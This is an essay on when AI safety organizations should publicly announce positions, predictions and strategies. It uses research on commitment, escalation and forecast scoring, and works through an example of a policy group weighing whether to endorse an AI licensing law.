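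Calling the wait an experiment should make it easier to change. If 14 days turns out to be pointless or too short, Anthropic can say it learned something, rather than having to explain why it is breaking or rewriting a promise. Tetlock's remark that people bolster what they can't undo suggests that staff will also judge the wait more fairly. But the label makes it just as easy to drop a measure that works but is inconvenient. People could tell these cases apart only if Anthropic had said in advance what result would lead it to lengthen or end the wait.

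The experiment may matter more than the delay. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic continued the practice as AI took over AI research, would postpone an automated researcher by about two weeks and expert-level AI by about four. He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining, during which other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are rough, and the model's forecasts had just proved badly wrong. Amodei considers the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

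Amodei had also explained why he changed his position on regulation. In an earlier essay in 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws because little else had seemed possible. He then argued that new evidence had made the risks undeniable, and singled out Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had revealed serious dangers to cybersecurity. Falk and Zimmermann would expect someone to present a reversal this way, by first pointing to what has changed. His explanation also means that he may have thought stronger laws were desirable all along, and changed only his estimate of what politicians would accept.

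Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, and that it had been facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. The announcement could therefore have served Anthropic's interests by pleasing both investors and critics, whatever Amodei believed about the risks. If the shares had fallen and he had kept to the delay anyway, outsiders would have had better evidence that he was acting on those beliefs.

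## When an AI safety organization should announce

Nobody can test whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have revised their 2023 plans more readily if they had published them later. An organization choosing when to announce its views has to rely on experiments with individuals, a few field studies, and its own estimate of what would be lost by delaying.

### The case for waiting

When an organization publishes a view early, its staff have a position to defend before they know much about the subject. In the experiments, stating a view early narrowed accountable people's thinking about policies and made students slower to use new information about a bowl of peas.

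An early announcement also changes the policy group's audience. Before the group endorses the licensing law, it answers partly to people whose opinions it can't guess. Afterward, the donors and allies who get in touch will mostly be people who liked the endorsement. The staff will then spend more time with an audience whose views they know, which encourages conformity in Tetlock's model.

The effects on hiring may last longest. A group known for supporting licensing will attract applicants who support it, hire people who can campaign for it, and win grants that pay their salaries. Two years later, some of them could lose their jobs if the group changed its position, and the people who would have argued for the change may never have applied. Such a group could be slow to change even if every member weighed evidence fairly. None of the experiments covers hiring, so this argument rests on common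 sense.

*Cached Selves*, a 2009 post by Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk on the forum LessWrong, warned that people who say things to attract donors or please allies tend to end up believing them. It described an experiment by Freedman and Fraser in which a volunteer asked homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yards. Of those who had received no earlier request, 19% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a three-inch version two weeks earlier and nearly half of those who had signed a petition to keep America beautiful. But the experiment measured whether people complied with a request, not whether they misjudged evidence. In 2021, one of the post's authors added that most of the related "priming" studies had probably failed to replicate, and that nobody should adopt the post's suggestions on the basis of the research it cited.

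Reversals can also damage trust, even when they are correct. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) told 602 people about a company that had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Each person then learned whether a partner had chosen to finish the product or cut the company's losses, and decided how much money to entrust to that partner. Participants entrusted 29% more to partners who had chosen to finish the product.

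Falk and Zimmermann expected audiences to forgive a change of mind when everyone can see that circumstances have changed. Here everyone could see the change, but people still preferred the partner who persisted. If funders react the same way, a group that endorses the law in September and withdraws its support in December will lose some of their trust. It could avoid the reversal by waiting until December to announce its view.

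### The case for announcing early

An organization that takes longer to write a better report may publish it too late to affect the decision. Congress can vote on a bill before a policy group has finished studying it, and an AI company may decide within weeks whether to release a model. *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?* (2022) notes that researchers have rarely studied how timing affects interest groups' influence, and proposes that early lobbying helps most when an organization has ample resources or a policy affects it heavily. If so, a policy group with six staff would gain less from speaking early than a large AI company.

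When an organization publishes its views before it feels sure of them, outside critics can correct its mistakes. One critic persuaded the AI Futures Project to drop an argument that AI progress would accelerate. The group might still believe that argument if it had kept its forecasting model private until it felt sure.

Some commitments work only if other people know about them. A promise to take no money from AI developers can reassure a Senate office only if the office has heard of it. A company willing to delay a model if its rivals do the same has to tell them so. In these cases, the commitment is useful because backing out would be awkward.

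Staying silent doesn't guarantee careful thought either. A group with no deadline and no reviewers may hold a few friendly meetings, adopt the view its director started with, and never have to justify it to anyone. It may also become as stubborn as a group that published its view. In another experiment, Dorison and colleagues had 1,589 people decide for themselves whether to finish the product. Some knew that an observer would see their choice, and others knew that the observer wouldn't. Both groups were about equally likely to persist. The researchers suggest that people may judge themselves as they expect others would, even in private. However, the participants were responding to a short story and had never had to defend an investment of their own.

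### A rough estimate of the cost

A group can weigh these arguments by estimating what it would lose by announcing now and not after further study:

cost = (chance that later evidence reverses the view) × (drop in the chance of acting on that evidence) × (harm of staying wrong)

Suppose the policy group thinks there is a 20% chance that three months of study would produce evidence that the licensing law is bad. If the group has announced nothing, it has a 90% chance of acting on that evidence. If it has published an endorsement, the chance falls to 60%. Continuing to campaign for a bad law would do 10 units of harm, so announcing now adds an expected 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6 units of harm. If a better format for the announcement limited the drop to 10 percentage points, the added harm would be 0.2 units.

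These numbers only illustrate the method. No study has measured the drop for organizations, and in experiments on individuals the effect ranged from noticeable among the students with the peas to almost none in large surveys. A group could try several values for the drop and see whether its decision changes.

The group then has to compare the loss with the gain from early influence. Suppose the right decision on the law is worth 100 units more than the wrong one, and speaking now would make Congress one percentage point more likely to follow the group's advice. That influence gains one unit if the advice is right and loses one if it is wrong. With an 80% chance of being right, the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units, which equals the loss. The group should therefore speak now if it expects to raise the chance that Congress follows its advice by more than one percentage point. With the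 better format, the threshold falls to a third of a point.

Greater uncertainty raises the loss from announcing and lowers the expected gain. If the group thought it had an even chance of reversing its view, the loss would rise to 1.5 units. The expected gain would fall to zero, however influential the group was, because it would be as likely to push Congress in the wrong direction as in the right one.

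An endorsement may do less harm than the formula implies if the group would not weigh evidence well while it waited. If the director has already made up her mind, the group's chance of acting on contrary evidence might be 70% even if it publishes nothing. An endorsement would then lower that chance by only 10 percentage points.

Publishing can also bring in evidence that the group would otherwise have missed. Suppose the law is a mistake, and the staff have a 50% chance of discovering this by themselves but a 90% chance if critics can read their argument. Suppose also that publishing makes the group more stubborn, so that it acts on a mistake it has discovered 60% of the time, compared with 90% if it had stayed silent. A silent group would then discover the mistake and act on it 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9), and a group that had published would do so 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6).

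### Reviewers and early drafts

The easiest precaution is to tell staff, before they start reading, that they will have to justify their conclusions to reviewers whose views they don't know. It also has the most direct experimental support, although the experiments were small and measured how people think, not whether organizations change course.

In a field as small as AI safety, staff may be able to guess what a reviewer thinks, so the group could tell staff that it will choose two reviewers at the end from a varied list of ten. In their chapter on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers write that peer review of draft reports can fail when reviewers think too much like the writers or feel intimidated by senior people with fixed opinions. A reviewer who hopes for a job at the group, or a grant from its main funder, is therefore a poor choice even if staff don't know her views.

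The group can also circulate drafts before its leaders state their opinions. Wilks's experiment with auditors supports this indirectly, since those who heard a partner's opinion before evaluating the evidence interpreted the evidence as more favorable to that opinion. The hardest part may be that the director would have to keep her opinion to herself for three months.

People agree less about when staff should start writing. In *Learning By Writing*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends starting almost immediately. He reads one to three prominent pieces on a question, then writes down a bold answer and defends it. Next he lists its weaknesses, reads whatever seems most likely to change his mind, and often argues for the opposite view. When he investigated whether human life had steadily improved, he first wrote that it had, then argued that hunter-gatherers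 had got some important things right that later societies lost. He now thinks both answers were wrong.

He writes early because a large question contains more smaller debates than he can read about, and a draft shows which ones matter. But the experiments by Carlson and Russo and by Jonas and colleagues suggest that an early answer can bias the reading that follows.

Karnofsky's method may avoid some of this danger because he expects the first draft to fail and switches sides as he writes. But he offers only his own experience as evidence, and he admits he finds it hard to notice when his view has changed. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Learning by writing*, one reader called his advice on writing and research very useful, and another had spent two years meaning to try the method but had not done so.

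A policy group could have two analysts draft opposite answers and then swap. Karnofsky seeks comments from acquaintances first, and later from experts and the public. He publishes when he can't easily find more problems and wants to see whether other people can. A group that said at the top of its paper that it was publishing for this reason would accept corrections more easily.

### Probabilities, conditions and review dates

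Salamon and Rayhawk suggest that people leave themselves "social lines of retreat" by avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to withdraw, or by announcing in advance that they often change their minds. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, give almost the opposite advice about definite claims. They complain that intelligence analysts protect themselves with words such as "could," which one reader may take to mean 20% and another 80%. An analyst who writes this way never has to retreat, because no outcome can prove her wrong, but she also can't learn how good her judgment is.

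Stating a view as a probability can satisfy both concerns. "There is a 70% chance that the agency will meet its deadlines" is definite enough to score, but the organization can later lower the estimate to 44% without admitting that 70% was a mistake.

The predicted event also has to be clear. Tetlock and Mellers use the "clairvoyance test," which a prediction passes if someone who could see the future would know whether it came true without asking what it meant. "The agency will decide at least 90% of applications within the legal deadline in its first year" passes, but "The agency will work well" doesn't.

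Some intelligence officials object that numbers make estimates look more rigorous than analysts intend. Tetlock and Mellers reply that if analysts mean anything from 10% to 70%, they should write that range. Numbers may make people more willing to update, but this is less certain. Forecasters in the 2014–2015 tournament revised their forecasts often, but they also received regular scores, which may be why.

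Tetlock and Mellers also want people to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and by how much. In their example, one camp thinks China's intentions are defensive and another thinks they are expansionist. If the Chinese navy became more aggressive than the first camp had expected, that camp might have to lower its confidence from 90% to 75%. This is the right change if the behavior is three times as likely under the rival view, since odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The camp would be embarrassed to break a rule it had announced, so the desire to look consistent, which normally discourages people from changing their minds, would encourage them to do so.

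Tetlock's earlier experts made similar promises and then changed their views too little. Research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, is also discouraging. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to abandon a failing new product. Neither giving them better information nor having them set their own stopping rules at launch made much difference. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, but did not eliminate the bias.

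The experiments concerned products, not policy views, but they suggest that the licensing group shouldn't write its own exit conditions. The outside reviewers could set them, for example by requiring the group to reconsider its endorsement if it puts the chance that the agency will meet its deadlines below 50%, or if the final bill lets the agency's head decide which models need a license.

If an organization sets a date to review its forecast, readers can more easily interpret its silence. When it publishes a dated note that it has reviewed the forecast and left it at 70%, readers can see that the staff still believe it. No experiment appears to have tested whether review dates make organizations more willing to change their views.

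The closest evidence comes from Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017). *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* presented some initial investments as "real options," which buy the right to continue later without an obligation to do so. People who had seen a project presented this way treated later bad news as worse and more important, and were less likely to persist. The policy group could describe its campaign as a three-month first stage and name the event that will determine whether there is a second.

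### Scoring the forecasts

Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies whose accuracy isn't scored get trapped in a cycle of blame. After an agency misses a threat, critics attack it, and it issues more warnings. When some of those warnings prove false, other critics attack it, and it issues fewer. The agency changes which mistakes it makes without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. An AI safety group could easily fall into the same pattern.

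In their chapter, Tetlock and Mellers list seven objections to holding analysts accountable for accuracy. The one most relevant to AI safety is that a good warning may prevent what it predicts. People still argue about whether the warnings of Y2K computer failures were a false alarm or whether programmers fixed the problem in time.

Suppose a group gives a 40% chance of a major AI-assisted attack on the power grid, Congress pays for new defenses, and no attack comes. The group receives a Brier score of 0.32. If the group had instead published a 40% chance without new defenses and a 10% chance with them, only the second forecast would be scored, and it would receive 0.02. But nobody could check the 40% forecast, even though Congress acted because of it. Forecasts can also cause what they predict. If a respected group forecasts that the licensing agency will fail, good engineers may decline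 to work there.

Deadlines for forecasts are often arbitrary. Tetlock and Mellers ask how to judge an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would fall apart within ten years but not within five. It fell apart in three, so he was wrong that it would last five years but much closer than most of his colleagues. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving probabilities for several dates.

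Some forecasters defend exaggerated warnings on the grounds that missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm. Ordinary scoring discourages exaggeration. Someone who believes that an attack has a 30% chance can expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.42 if she publishes 30% and 0.60 if she publishes 60%. She can still argue that a 30% chance justifies expensive precautions, but she should present that as a position rather than as part of her forecast. Readers who care more about missed dangers than false alarms can also calculate a second score that gives missed dangers extra weight.

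Unexpected events can make a forecast look better or worse than it was. Tetlock and Mellers point out that luck matters less over many forecasts, but a small policy group may make only ten a year. Suppose the right forecast is 44% in each of ten unrelated cases. About a quarter of the time, a group that wrongly stayed at 70% in all ten would still score better than a group that moved to 44%. A year of scores is therefore weak evidence about a small group's judgment.

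Groups could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, just as a weather forecaster could score well by predicting no rain for every summer day in Phoenix. Outsiders should therefore choose some of the questions, and readers should compare groups only on questions that all the groups have answered.

Proponents of scoring reply that a rough measure with known flaws is much better than none. This is convincing for forecasts that come due within a year or two, especially since accountability for accuracy worked at least as well in the tournament as accountability for process. Scoring can't help with very distant forecasts or with positions.

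The first organization to publish its scores also takes a risk. Tetlock and Mellers warn that an agency could lose credibility by revealing its mistakes instead of earning credit for honesty, and that its forecasts might look poor beside prediction markets' forecasts. People in the effective altruism movement, which encourages its organizations to be open about failure, have discussed a similar problem since at least 2016. If readers respond harshly when an organization volunteers a mistake, that organization will disclose less, and so will others that see the response.

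When a group discloses its errors, readers should compare them with the errors that silent groups are probably hiding, not with a perfect record. Readers still shouldn't excuse every failure, because a group could admit small errors to distract from large ones. A funder could make it harder to hide errors, or to admit only small ones, by requiring all the groups it supports to publish forecasts on the same questions.

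### People who did not write the position

In the experiments with executives, bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better than any other method. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this method in a working organization in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it. The usual explanation is that people persist because they feel responsible for the original choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for the classic 1976 study of that effect.

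The new person also has to be a real outsider. In an experiment in *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), 55 students took over a company after someone else had invested $5 million in a division that then did badly. They had $10 million to divide between that division and a better one. Students who had imagined the first person's thoughts and feelings put about 0.6 standard deviations more into the failing division than those who had tried to be objective. A second experiment, about a disappointing employee, had a similar result. In a third, with 33 economics students, those who had just written about working with other people invested more in the failing division than those who had written about working alone.

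These experiments were small, and two of the three results were barely statistically significant. Still, a colleague who has lunch with the endorsement's author every day probably feels more connected to her than the students did to a stranger. A new analyst on the same team may therefore add little independence.

The new executives also had the authority to decide whether to stop, whereas an outside reviewer usually gives advice that the director can ignore. The group could give its reviewers more power by promising to publish their conclusion beside its own, or by letting them suspend an endorsement until the board votes on it again.

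However, Boulding and colleagues found that it was better to keep the same decision maker when people had first seen a project as a real option. The group may therefore not need a newcomer for a strategy it clearly presented as a trial, though it would need one for an endorsement it had presented as final.

A more demanding method is adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed for scientific disputes. Opponents agree on a test before they see the results, and each side accepts that it could lose. Tetlock and Mellers recommend it for intelligence agencies but are unsure how well it would work in politics. One difficulty appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, where even a good question was likely to settle little of the participants' disagreement. How quickly a licensing agency works should be easier to test.

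### Positions, predictions and strategies

The table applies the cost formula to three announcements the policy group might make this week. The numbers are again only illustrations.

| Announcement | Chance of a major change | Drop in the chance of acting on it | Harm of staying wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the agency will probably meet its deadlines | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.08 |
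| Position: Congress should pass the law | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Strategy: we will spend next year drafting license conditions | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.75 |

Predictions are usually the safest views to publish early. An organization will probably revise them, but readers expect this, and a wrong forecast does limited harm unless someone acts on it. An early record also helps protect staff against hindsight bias. A prediction that becomes the organization's slogan is riskier, because the organization would then have to defend it like a position.

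An AI safety organization should wait longer before announcing a position, unless a decision is coming soon and the organization has a realistic chance of influencing it. If it must speak, it can often support particular provisions without endorsing a whole bill.

A group commits itself to a strategy mostly by hiring people and signing contracts, so it gains little by postponing the announcement if it does those things anyway. It should begin with a short trial and hire permanent staff only after a review. The exception is a commitment that depends on other people knowing about it, such as refusing industry money. The group should announce that refusal as soon as it is sure it can keep the promise.

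For the licensing law, the group could first publish its 70% forecast, the evidence that would change it and a review date three months away. It would not yet endorse the bill, but it could tell Senate negotiators that the bill should define which models need a license and give the agency enough staff to meet its deadlines, since both changes would improve the law whatever the group later decides. Its analysts would know from the start that outside reviewers will question them, and the director would keep her opinion to herself.

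When the report on the foreign regulator lowers the forecast to 44%, the group would publish the new number and explain the change. It would have no endorsement to withdraw. At the end of the three months, the reviewers would question the staff, and the group would announce its position.

If the Senate scheduled a vote for next week, the group would have to decide sooner. With the illustrative numbers, an ordinary endorsement would be worthwhile only if it could shift the outcome by more than one percentage point. That threshold would fall to a third of a point if the group endorsed the current text with exit conditions set by the reviewers and a date for reconsidering, provided those additions made the group more willing to change its mind.
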